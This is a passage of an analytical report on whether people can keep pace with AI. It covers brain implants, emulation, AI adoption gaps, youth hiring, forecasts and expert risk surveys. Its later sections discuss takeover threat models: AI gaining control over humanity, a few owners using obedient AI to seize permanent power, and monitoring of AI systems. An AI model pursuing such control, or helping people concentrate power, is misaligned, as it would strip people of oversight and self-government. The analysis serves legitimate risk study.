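The evidence on merging with machines comes mostly from medical trials. In November 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration allowed Neuralink to begin a "pivotal" trial of its brain implant in people with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses them (Dent, 2026, *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients*). Companies use pivotal trials to seek approval for a product. Neuralink says it has worked with more than 30 participants, but the implant remains experimental, and a successful trial would not automatically allow the company to sell it (Silverman, 2026, *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*).

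The most impressive results come from Casey Harrell, a man with ALS whose implant turns his attempts to speak into words. *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) describes a study of his two years of daily use without researchers present, during which he worked full time. The researchers' 2025 preprint gave his average speed as 56 words a minute, compared with about 150 in ordinary conversation. In 2023, two other teams reported 62 and 78 words a minute with different patients, so speeds have not obviously risen since.

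If a word carries about 10 bits of information, 56 words a minute is roughly 9 bits a second. Vinge thought that even 100 bits a second would greatly help stroke patients, and that a connection to the optic nerve might carry a million bits a second. He warned that the optic nerve connection would require surgeons to place an enormous web of electrodes with great precision, and that adding a fast connection alongside the brain's existing ones would be far harder.

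Other trials are also small. Paradromics (2026) announced in September that the first person with its fully implanted device, a woman in Michigan, had used it to talk with her grandchildren by phone. Hahn, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of intracortical microelectrode arrays in people with implanted brain–computer interfaces*, studied 14 people who had received the same kind of electrode over a 20-year period. Most of the implants kept detecting which movements the person intended, in some cases for up to 7.3 years.

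These devices can transform a paralysed person's life, but they restore abilities that healthy people already have. A healthy person can send words to a computer faster by speaking, without surgery. None of these results shows an implant improving anyone's reasoning, as it would have to for people to keep pace with AI.

### How far away emulation is

Copying a mind is much further off. Shulman relied on a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom whose estimates suggested that human emulation might be feasible by mid-century. In 2024 researchers published the complete wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, or roughly 600,000 times as many. A working copy also requires more than a wiring diagram. Biologists published the wiring of a roundworm with 302 neurons in 1986, but for decades afterwards nobody could reproduce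 all of its behaviour on a computer, partly because the diagram doesn't show how strongly each connection acts.

Uploaded people might also need a lot of computing power. Kurzweil estimated that uploading a particular person could take as many as 10^19 calculations a second. At that rate, all the chips OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 could run about 44 uploaded people, compared with the 25 million AI workers in the earlier estimate. His figure may be much too high, since nobody knows how much detail an emulation needs. Still, AI developers can redesign their models to use less computing power, while an emulation has to stay faithful to a brain that wasn't designed for computers.

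### Whether enhancement would come too late

This suggests that AI will be far ahead before anyone can enhance or copy a mind. Hanson assumed that ordinary AI would be less than halfway to human ability when the first ems arrived, which now looks very unlikely. Many AI researchers never expected emulation to come first. In a survey by Bostrom and Vincent Müller, 46 percent of respondents at conferences on artificial general intelligence chose brain emulation as a likely contributor to human-level AI, but none of the respondents from the 100 most cited AI authors did, according to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*.

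Medicine also moves more slowly than software, because surgeons must operate on each patient and researchers have to wait to see whether an implant lasts. If METR's time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow tenfold during a one-year trial.

Supporters of enhancement reply that advanced AI could speed up the research. Millions of AI workers might find ways to scan a brain or connect to it that human scientists would take a century to find. This seems plausible, and faster research would probably help emulation more than implants. Researchers can't learn in a month whether an implant will last seven years, but they could scan the preserved brains of people who had died and test the copies on a computer.

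Under this reply, AI would still overtake people first. They could catch up only if whoever controlled the AI, or the AI itself, chose to help them. A few owners with obedient AI could enhance themselves and refuse everyone else. Enhancement would then reinforce an existing division of power and could do little to prevent one. If humans had already lost control of the AI, they would have no way to make it enhance them.

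Even people who caught up might not keep pace for long. Hanson expects people to understand brains so poorly that they could make only limited changes to an emulated mind, whereas AI developers can redesign a model from scratch. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman, Anna Salamon says that emulation is not "a stable resting point" but might help people build safe AI. That could be its best use, since copied researchers with human values could do a lot of safety work quickly, provided they existed before the AI they were meant to make safe.

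### Rulers who don't die

Longer lives could make an individual singularity permanent. Past dictators have all died, giving rivals and heirs a chance to divide their power. If a regime has an 80 percent chance of passing on absolute power intact each time its ruler dies, its chance of surviving five successions is 0.8^5, or about 33 percent. A ruler who never aged, or who moved into a computer and kept backups, would avoid these successions.

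Such a ruler might also become more dangerous. Someone who hopes to live for thousands of years has more to lose, and could see every other person as a possible threat for all that time. If AI did all the work, the ruler would have no practical need for other people, and so less reason to tolerate the risk. But starting a conflict is risky too, so having more to lose might equally make a long-lived ruler cautious.

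The argument overstates the role of old age, because insiders overthrow most dictators who fall. The political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, and insiders removed about two thirds of them in coups. A ruler who stopped ageing would still face generals and ministers who wanted the job. Longer life would make personal rule permanent only if the ruler could also replace those people with loyal AI or with copies like those Shulman describes.

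Vinge saw a different limit. He thought a mind that never grew would resemble "a repeating tape loop" after a few thousand years, while one that kept growing would eventually have little in common with the person it once was. An immortal ruler might therefore become a different person, but the subjects would still have a ruler. Permanent rule also does not strictly require a long life, since loyal AI could keep enforcing a ruler's orders after the ruler died.

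## Who has gained and lost from AI so far

Nobody has yet kept pace with AI by merging with it. For now, people gain from AI by using it at work or school, or by owning the companies that sell it, and they lose mainly when employers stop hiring for work it can do. The gap between the first to benefit and everyone else may persist. It may also close, as it largely did between rich and poor countries with mobile phones, or widen, as the gap in output per person between Britain and Mali did after 1800.

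### Who uses AI

Microsoft estimated in *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) that 24.7 percent of working-age people in the Global North and 14.1 percent in the Global South used generative AI in the second half of 2025, up from 22.9 and 13.1 percent in the first half. The gap grew from 9.8 to 10.6 percentage points, but people in the Global North were about 1.75 times as likely to use AI in both periods. If use keeps spreading, the gap must eventually narrow because no country can exceed 100 percent, but people in the Global North could still use AI much more intensively.

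In January 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude use per person was evening out across American states at a rate that would make it equal within two to five years. It found no such convergence between countries.

Price explains part of the difference. A $20 monthly subscription costs $240 a year, which is 0.4 percent of annual pay for the Seattle worker in Coefficient Giving's example and 12 percent for the worker in Lilongwe. Free versions help, but they usually have tighter limits.

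A quarter of US businesses and more than 60 percent of computing and publishing firms use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026. In the third quarter of 2026, Gallup found that 53 percent of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, up from 45 percent a year earlier. The share using it daily rose from 10 to 16 percent. Daily use grew proportionally faster, so a good part of the change is among people who had already tried AI.

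French figures look much higher, mainly because the Banque de France's survey left out the smallest firms and counted experiments as use. The bank questioned some 7,000 firms between February and April, and found that 67 percent of firms with at least 20 employees used generative AI (Genre and Parpais 2026). After an adjustment for industry, small firms were not far behind large ones, at 64 percent for those with 20 to 49 employees and 83 percent for those with 1,000 or more.

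Even among the French firms that used AI, only 31 percent said it had already made them more productive, or about 21 percent of all firms in the survey's scope. The most common main obstacle to using AI more, cited by 38 percent of firms, was a lack of uses for it. Over the next three years, the firms expect larger productivity gains and somewhat fewer jobs, but no significant fall in their prices. If they are right, most of the benefit will go to owners and perhaps the remaining staff, and little to customers. But competition may force prices down anyway.

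The differences between workers are larger than those between firms. HRD's *Generative AI use at work nearly doubled in a year* reports that 44 percent of Canadians in jobs that usually require a degree had used generative AI at work, compared with 10 percent in jobs that require a high school diploma or less and 3 percent in jobs with no formal requirements. Much of this gap must come from the work itself, since a roofer has less use for a chatbot than an architect does. But Statistics Canada, which collected the figures, didn't separate the effects of people's tasks, their employers' policies and their access to the tools.

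Young Canadian workers are less likely than those aged 25 to 54 to have used AI in jobs such as medicine and engineering, where it can help with much of the work but is less likely to replace the worker. HR Reporter's *How many Canadian workers are using GenAI?* puts the shares at 39.1 percent for those aged 15 to 24 and 56.9 percent for the older group.

### Who has the computers and the best models

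Computing power is far more concentrated than the use of AI. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz and colleagues, 2025) found that the United States had about 75 percent of the computing power in its dataset and China about 15 percent. The dataset covered only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world's total, so the true shares could differ considerably. The share owned by companies rather than governments or universities rose from 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025.

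Epoch AI's figures for the end of 2025 imply that the five leading developers together used between 35 and 53 percent of the world's AI computing power.

The companies sell much of what they produce with this computing power, and a student in Lagos who pays for a leading model gets the same one as a banker in New York. This is unusual for such an expensive technology. But the companies also have stronger models that they don't sell. For example, mathematicians everywhere could read the proofs OpenAI released in October, but they couldn't give the unreleased model their own problems.

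Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit how much the leading companies can keep to themselves. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that these models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. Its estimate a year earlier, made by a different method, was about a year. The best open-weight models are now Chinese and are still some months behind.

A fixed lag matters more when growth is faster, as with Davidson's economies. When METR's time horizon doubled every seven months, a model six months behind the leader could do tasks 55 percent as long as the leader's. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, it can do tasks only 31 percent as long.

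### Young people in exposed jobs

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence that some people are losing work because of AI. It uses the payroll company ADP's records on 3.5 to 5 million full-time American employees a month, at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. The study sorts occupations into five groups by "exposure", meaning how much of the work a language model could do or speed up, and follows employment from November 2022, when ChatGPT was released.

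Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of jobs and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (89 workers instead of 110 for every 100 at the start). In July 2025 the shortfall was 15 percent.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no comparable gap for older workers. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10 percent in the two most exposed groups. They also found no widespread job losses. Employment rose by 6 percent in the whole sample and by 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

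Few young people lost their jobs because of this. Employers hired fewer of them, and base pay didn't diverge in the same way, so the people harmed were mostly those who weren't hired. Payroll records don't show what they did instead. Some presumably took less exposed work, but not enough to make up the difference, since total employment in the age group fell by 1.9 percent.

How people use AI also seems to matter. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's classification of conversations with Claude to separate jobs in which people mostly hand tasks over to AI from those in which they mostly work with it. Young people's employment fell in the first kind of job and was flat or rising in the second. One plausible reason for the age difference is that language models are good at knowledge that people write down and teach, which is most of what new graduates have to offer, while experienced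 workers also know things that nobody has written down.

The evidence that AI caused the gap is weaker than the evidence that the gap exists. Iscenko and Millet (2026) call the AI explanation flawed, and exposed occupations had begun to diverge from others before ChatGPT. Rising interest rates, a popular alternative explanation because they hit technology companies in 2022, don't seem to explain much of the gap either. It kept widening long after rates had peaked, and adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates hardly changed it.

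Education is harder to separate from exposure to AI. In the main regression of Brynjolfsson and colleagues, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 17.9 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation cut this to 9.1 points, and also adjusting for interest rates and remote work left 8.0 points, which is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. A general slump in graduate hiring could therefore explain much of the result. But adjusting for the share of graduates might also remove a real effect of AI, since AI is especially good at work that people learn at university. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive rather than causal, and note that the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys.

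A French study gives partial support. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, in *Generative AI*, published by the Banque de France in October 2026, found that since late 2022 permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in the occupations that AI can most easily do or assist. The decline was 75,000 permanent contracts a year among people aged 21 to 29, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reports that junior hiring fell 28 percent in office occupations and that the jobs people can do from home are also the easiest to automate.

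Fewer contracts also ended, so young people who already had jobs were more likely to keep them. Bergeaud and colleagues compared firms as well and found that total employment at heavy users of AI did not differ significantly from employment at other firms. This is a closer test than comparing occupations, because it looks at firms that actually use AI. But successful, growing firms may be the first to adopt new tools, and their growth could hide job losses caused by AI.

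Canadian evidence points the other way. Statistics Canada's *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026) showed employment generally growing between November 2022 and December 2025, whether or not jobs were exposed to AI. The agency's later study of hiring, the subject of MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*, found that hiring of young people had also fallen in jobs with little exposure, which is hard to attribute to AI. The Bank of Canada did find that the risk of unemployment had risen in highly exposed jobs, mostly because unemployed people found it harder to get hired, but it measured the rise from 2019, three years before ChatGPT's release.

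AI has probably reduced hiring of young people in some of the jobs most exposed to it. Researchers found similar patterns in the United States and France, and SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, cites similar findings from Britain. The size of the effect is very uncertain. If the effect is real, it divides people already in a profession from those trying to enter it.

### Call centres

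Customer service should be one of the first industries to shrink, because chatbots can already do much of the work. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, by the workforce data company Revelio Labs, puts worldwide call center headcount 5.3 percent below its peak in December 2023. In Revelio's 70 quarterly readings since 2009, headcount was lower than a year earlier only in the eight most recent.

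Many call-centre workers in middle-income countries took the job as a first step into office work. Until ChatGPT's release, call-centre employment there grew in line with other office jobs. Since then it has stalled or fallen, while those jobs have kept growing. Of the call-centre workers who move on, only 10.8 percent go into technical support, software and similar roles, where median pay is 7 to 13 percent higher. Half go to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for lower pay.

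The Philippines has so far escaped the decline. Its contact centres and related businesses added about 60,000 workers in 2025 and employed 1.68 million, according to the economist JC Punongbayan's opinion piece in The Straits Times, *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). Industry figures cited by Fortune show that call-centre employment there nearly doubled between 2016 and 2025. In September 2025, however, the American software company Salesforce said it had cut 4,000 customer service roles.

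These figures can all be right. The global decline began in rich countries, and companies may be moving some of the remaining work to places with lower wages. AI could help the Philippines for a while if it lets Filipino workers handle harder calls that companies used to keep in their home countries. Punongbayan points out that we can't tell from total employment how many people the industry would have hired without AI. The industry has also lowered its best-case target for 2028 from 2.5 million workers to 2.14 million. The new target requires growth of about 4 percent a year, close to the 3.7 percent of 2025, so the old target may simply have been too ambitious.

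### Weaker and stronger performers

AI might narrow the differences between individuals by helping weaker workers most. The best-known evidence comes from customer service. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied about 5,000 support agents at a company that introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant suggested replies, and the agents resolved 15 percent more problems an hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents became faster and better. The most skilled became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell a little.

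The assistant was trained on past conversations, including those of the best agents, so it spread their methods to the other agents. This helped new agents and the company. The best agents gained the least, even though they had supplied much of the useful knowledge.

A trial with small-business owners in Kenya had the opposite result. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis and colleagues gave a random group an AI adviser. Owners who had been doing well before the trial improved their business results by about 15 percent, while those who had been doing badly did about 8 percent worse. The weaker owners seem to have asked for help with harder problems. Unlike a support agent, who can paste in a good answer, a business owner has to judge which advice to follow and then carry it out.

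Both studies used models that are now very old. Three newer trials of AI tutors, reported in 2026, also disagree. In Sierra Leone, pupils whose teachers led them in using Google's Gemini tutor for eight weeks gained 0.26 standard deviations in mathematics, more than a year of typical progress, according to Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (2026). That would move an average pupil from the 50th to about the 60th percentile. The stronger pupils gained most, so the tutor widened the gap within the classroom. It might still narrow the gap between Sierra Leone and richer countries, where good teachers are easier to find. Google was testing its own product, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

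*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) tested the learning site Khan Academy with an AI tutor in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. Access alone did very little for pupils, who seldom used the tutor and made small gains, similar to those from Khan Academy without AI. In Sierra Leone, teachers led the sessions, which may explain much of the difference in results.

More access to AI is not always an advantage. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu et al., 2026) compared sections of the same courses across 30 instructors at a US university. Access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move an average student down to about the 36th percentile. Perhaps students let the tutor do work they needed to practise.

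### Which gaps are closing

Many of these sources have data from only one date, so the Canadian gap between graduates' jobs and other jobs, for example, could be growing or shrinking. The table covers the comparisons that show whether a gap widened or narrowed, either because someone measured it twice or because a study compared people with and without AI.

| Gap between | What happened | Pattern |
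|---|---|---|
| American states in use of Claude | Use per person became more equal | Catching up |
| Newer and experienced support agents | Newer agents gained more from the assistant | Catching up |
| Open-weight and closed models | The estimated lag fell to about three months in 2025, and is still some months | Catching up at first, then persisting |
| Rich and poor countries in use of AI | The ratio stayed at about 1.75, and the difference grew by 0.8 points | Persisting or widening |
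| Young workers in exposed and other jobs | The shortfall grew from 15 to 19 percent | Widening |
| Stronger and weaker business owners in Kenya | The stronger gained and the weaker lost | Widening |
| Stronger and weaker pupils in Sierra Leone | The stronger gained more | Widening within the class |

People who are behind most often catch up when they only need to get an AI tool or copy its answer. Gaps tend to widen when people also need good judgment, or when an employer can use the tool instead of them. This is a rough pattern from only a handful of studies, but it would explain why AI can help a new support agent do the job well and also make it harder for the next applicant to get hired.

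### Why present gaps may not last

All of these studies cover a period in which AI still needs people for most work. The gaps depend on what people add, which would change if AI outperformed everyone. Suppose one support agent resolves 10 problems a day and another resolves 6, and their employer introduces different kinds of AI.

| Kind of AI | Stronger agent | Weaker agent | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
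| None | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Makes each agent 50 percent more productive | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Could resolve 8 a day alone, and agents copy it when it is better | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Could resolve 20 a day alone, and agents copy it | 20 | 20 | 0 |

A researcher studying the agents with the third kind of AI would correctly report that it helped the weaker one and reduced inequality. With the fourth kind, the agents are equal, and the employer needs neither of them. A narrowing skill gap may therefore be an early sign that AI is about to replace both workers, and it is little help in predicting their later incomes.

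Experienced workers may be safe for the same temporary reason. They know things that AI has not learned, but employers now record more of what they do, and AI could learn from those records as it did from the best support agents. If that happened, 50-year-olds might quite suddenly lose their advantage over 22-year-olds. The profession would also have fewer younger workers to succeed them, because employers had hired and trained fewer beginners.

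The jobs and wages counted in the labour studies are also the wrong measure of gains in a fully automated economy, where most income might go to the owners of capital. None of the studies measures who owns capital.

Today's gaps in ownership and computing power are better guides, since both would still matter if AI needed no human help. But a government could change them by taxing the owners or taking over the data centres, and cheaper chips could spread computing power more widely. The use of AI inside the leading companies is harder to follow from outside. National surveys record whether millions of ordinary workers and firms use AI, but not how far a company's best unreleased model is ahead of the one it sells.

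## What forecasters, experts and the public expect

Leaders of the top AI companies can see their own unreleased models, so their predictions may reflect information that outsiders lack. They also earn more if investors and customers believe that AI will soon be extremely capable. Elon Musk has made the most predictions and is one of the few people who give separate dates for the individual and collective thresholds.

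### Musk's two dates

In April 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human around the end of 2025, and smarter than all humans within five years, according to *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year* (Morris, 2024). That October, in an interview quoted by New Atlas, he said AI might do anything a human can do within a year or two, and match all humans combined about three years after that. At Davos in January 2026 he expected AI to be smarter than any one human by the end of that year or the next, and smarter than all humans combined by 2030 or 2031, according to *Musk Predicts AI Will Outpace Human Intelligence by 2026* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, 2026). In June he estimated that the later milestone was four or five years away, and in July about five. At the end of August he wrote that AI would do anything digital "at a superhuman level"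 by the end of 2027.

| When Musk spoke | AI passes any one human | AI passes all humans together |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Around the end of 2025 | By 2029 |
| October 2024 | 2025 or 2026 | 2028 or 2029 |
| January 2026 | By the end of 2026 or 2027 | 2030 or 2031 |
| June and July 2026 | No date | 2030 or 2031 |
| August 2026 | By the end of 2027, for digital work | No date |

Musk's first predicted date moved back by two years in 28 months, and his second by about as much, so both thresholds are nearly as far off as they were when he started making these predictions. Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, concludes that Musk pushed the date back without saying so. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of claims about AI, offered each time to bet him a million dollars and got no reply.

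The comparison is slightly unfair, since the August prediction leaves out physical work and demands superhuman ability at everything else. Changing a forecast is also reasonable when the evidence changes. But a good forecaster should sometimes move dates earlier as well as later, and anyone who expects to push a date back again next year should give the later date now. Musk has pushed back dates for other products too. Morris notes that Musk once planned to fly to Mars by 2024 and spent years promising that self-driving Teslas would arrive soon.

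Musk never specified a test, so nobody can say exactly how wrong he was. AI has now solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for years, but it still falls short of Epoch AI's standard for an employee. Musk could point to the mathematics and call his first date nearly right, while Marcus could argue from the employee standard that even 2027 is much too early.

Musk's two dates have shifted more than the gap between them, which has stayed at roughly three to five years. If he is right about the gap, AI would cross the individual threshold several years before the collective one.

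The Economist's *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), an interview published in July, reports that Musk expects humans to no longer be in control in ten years, or around 2036. That would be about five years after the date by which he expects AI to pass humanity's combined intelligence. The owners of AI, including Musk, would lose control along with everybody else. He also predicts an "age of amazing abundance" and says he has decided to look on the bright side, a choice that The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* calls convenient for his own interests.

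### Altman, Amodei and Kurzweil

Sam Altman's predictions are harder to classify. In late 2025 he said he would be very surprised if by 2030 there were no models "that do things that we ourselves cannot do". *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) presents this in its headline as a prediction about human intelligence in general. But a pocket calculator does things that people can't, so the statement alone commits him to very little. He was more specific about superintelligence, saying he would start to recognise it when AI made scientific discoveries that humans could not make on their own. The same article reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expects AI to beat humans "in almost everything" by 2027.

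In February 2026 Altman made a prediction about humanity as a whole. He told a summit in India that by the end of 2028 more of the world's intellectual capacity could be inside data centres than outside them, according to Outlook Business. This sounds wilder than it is. By Epoch AI's figures, all the world's AI chips could do the work of roughly 200 million people at the end of 2025, counting only tasks that AI can already do. Capacity to run a given model grows about 3.4-fold a year, so three years later the number would be:

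200 million × 3.4^3 = 7.9 billion

The world has about 5 billion people of working age. If intellectual capacity means hours of work, Altman's date is therefore plausible even if the models stop improving. But this measure counts workers as if each worked alone, like the ten doctors without a receptionist, so his prediction could come true without AI reaching the collective threshold.

In 2005 Ray Kurzweil predicted that machines would reach human level by 2029 and that the singularity would come in 2045, when the machine intelligence created in a single year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence. He repeated both dates in 2024. The 16-year gap between them is much longer than Musk's, partly because the second date marks something far beyond the collective threshold. Kurzweil also expects people to merge with the machines, so he doesn't think of 2045 as the year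 humanity loses.

According to Fortune, Bill Gates thinks AI is moving too fast for any expert to know whether it will replace workers in one year or in ten.

### When researchers expect human-level AI

Researchers give later dates in surveys. In autumn 2023, Katja Grace and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals, about 15 percent of those they invited. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. For machines that could do every occupation, it was 2116.

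The two median dates are 69 years apart. They should be almost the same, because an occupation consists of tasks, and machines that could do every task could do every occupation. Sarma and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation, think the later date also reflects the time employers would take to adopt the machines, but Grace asked only when automation would be feasible. The respondents seem to have imagined different things when they read "task" and "occupation", so neither median is very reliable. Even when the definition stays the same, asking the question differently can move the answer by 10 to 15 years.

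The direction of change is more informative. Since a similar survey in 2022, the researchers' first median had moved 13 years earlier and their second 48 years earlier. Musk's predicted dates, by contrast, were moving later.

The best recent source is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, a regular survey of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry. It also includes "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions, and members of the public. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panelists answered questions in April and May 2026. The institute defined artificial general intelligence as a commercial system that does two things:

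- It outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in that job.
- It costs at most five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039. Superforecasters said 2047. Including the 20 percent chance that the panel doesn't agree by 2100, the experts' forecasts imply only about a 40 percent chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), and the even-odds date moves to the late 2050s. News reports could easily mistake 2050 for the date by which experts think AGI is as likely as not.

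Forecasters answering the question must also predict what a panel will agree on, which may lag behind what AI can do. Similar wording has misled readers before. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its first LEAP report after critics pointed out that it had presented predictions of how panelists would vote as if they were probabilities (see the discussion under *Introducing LEAP*).

None of these questions compares AI with humanity as a whole. LEAP compares AI with a very good professional, one job at a time, and Grace's survey compares it with human workers at each task. Only a few individuals have given dates for the collective threshold, and the two most prominent of them sell AI.

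One LEAP question comes close to Vinge's idea of the singularity. Panelists rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Vinge compared the singularity to the rise of humankind, so level 10 roughly matches his idea. On average, experts gave level 10 an 11 percent chance and superforecasters gave it 8.5 percent. Both groups considered level 8 most likely. Among panelists who had answered the question nine months earlier, the average rose by 0.2 levels for experts and 0.39 for superforecasters, but barely changed for the public.

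### How well the forecasters have done

LEAP's panelists may prove too cautious on at least one question. The median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80 percent success by 2030, and superforecasters expected it by 2028. Both groups expected AI to reach tasks of about three and a half hours, at the same success rate, by the end of 2026. On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, just short of those year-end forecasts. If task length kept doubling every 3.6 months, METR's latest estimate, it would reach eight hours about five months later.

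Some forecasters who expect earlier dates have a fairly good short-term record. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reviews its volunteers' predictions for 2025, which were about right on test scores and too low on the industry's revenue. The volunteers' median date for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task was 2030, twenty years before LEAP's date for a less demanding standard. Their record is some reason to prefer the earlier dates, though predicting test scores a year ahead is a different skill from predicting when AI will surpass people.

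Forecasts by large groups have a good record on other subjects. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions, in which events generally happened about as often as the forecasts implied, though forecasts in some highly consequential areas were systematically biased. The answers to all of those questions could be checked within a few years. Sarma and colleagues point out that forecasts of general AI have no such record, since none has reached its target date, and that people with the same training who see the same data still disagree widely. They want forecasters to be independent of the organisations whose future they predict, although they had language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic write most of their own first draft.

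### Whether experts fear AI or its owners more

One question in Grace's survey was about the whole species. In it, 1,321 researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median estimate was 5 percent and their mean was 16.2 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high estimates.

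For the same paper, the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk answered a similar question before the event, and their mean answer was 50.5 percent. In February 2026, before a private summit, 59 leaders and thinkers from AI safety and related fields gave a median answer of 25 percent to a comparable question. The wording and dates differ, but much of the spread must come from who was asked, because people who think AI is harmless rarely attend events about its dangers or work in AI safety.

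A dictatorship that used obedient AI might not count as disempowerment of the species because, as Bales argues, a human would still be deciding. Experts therefore have to be asked about that case separately, and the closest survey is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). Between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries rated 24 risks over three rounds, seeing each other's anonymous answers before revising their own. Assuming organisations took no new precautions, the experts gave "power centralization" an 18 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, and AI that pursues the wrong goals about 17 percent. Assuming practical, affordable precautions, the figures were 11 and 9 percent.

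So these experts consider a few people with too much power about as dangerous as AI that nobody controls. But the 18 percent is less alarming than it sounds, because Saeri and colleagues counted anything that cost more than $100 billion as a catastrophe, and that is less than a thousandth of the world's yearly output. Their definition of power centralization also includes an unfair distribution of benefits, so an expert who expected only a large increase in inequality could have given the same answer as one who expected a coup.

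Selection may also have raised the numbers. Of the 826 experts whose invitations the researchers could track, 20 percent completed the survey. The rest of the panel came through professional networks and a public self-nomination form. The experts rated only the risks they knew about, and those who study power concentration probably take it seriously.

LEAP has a narrower question that can be checked later. Of the world's ten largest economies, the Economist Intelligence Unit now classes two, China and Russia, as authoritarian. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert expects little change by 2040, but gives about a 25 percent chance that at least two of the other eight will have become authoritarian by that year if AI matches or surpasses the best humans by 2030. In the same scenario, the median expert gives a 5 percent chance of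 an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2050. These figures can't be compared directly as the odds of a takeover by a few people and a takeover by machines, because a country can become authoritarian without one person owning the machines, and AI could take control without killing anyone.

People who work on AI safety also seem to have shifted their attention. At the February summit, 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more resources for preventing people from seizing power with AI, while on average they wanted slightly less for preventing AI from seizing it. One critic objected that the organisers had invited people with similar views and promoted essays about human takeovers beforehand. An organiser replied that attendees themselves had upvoted many of those essays.

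### Who people expect to gain

Experts are more hopeful about AI than the public. In LEAP's spring survey, 57.5 percent of experts and 69.8 percent of superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years, compared with 42 percent of the public. Experts were also more likely than the public to think AI would make people better at solving problems (73 percent to 49 percent). Experts and the public both mostly expected it to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships.

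A country can benefit while many of its people lose, so these answers are weak evidence of who gains. In 2024, the Pew Research Center asked Americans about their own prospects. Only 24 percent of adults expected AI to benefit them, and 43 percent expected it to harm them. Among AI experts, 76 percent expected to benefit. Both groups could be right if AI mostly rewards those who build and understand it, because each was answering about itself. Commentators usually assume instead that one group must be misinformed.

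## Who should control advanced AI

In the survey by Saeri and colleagues, experts thought a few people with too much power were about as dangerous as AI that pursues the wrong goals. Precautions against one danger can make the other worse. If a single, closely guarded project built all advanced AI, its staff could take more care to keep the AI under control, but whoever ran the project would find it easier to seize power. The best arrangement therefore depends partly on whether a takeover by AI or by a few people would be worse.

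### Whether a human ruler would be worse than an AI

Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025) that a human who seized power might be a worse ruler than an AI. He found the AI models of the time nicer, more patient and more honest than people, which he attributes to their training. Evolution rewarded humans for selfishness whenever they could get away with it, and selfish people often still do well, but developers can try to reward an AI only for good behaviour. They can also monitor what it does, and even some of what it thinks, far more closely than any society monitors its members.

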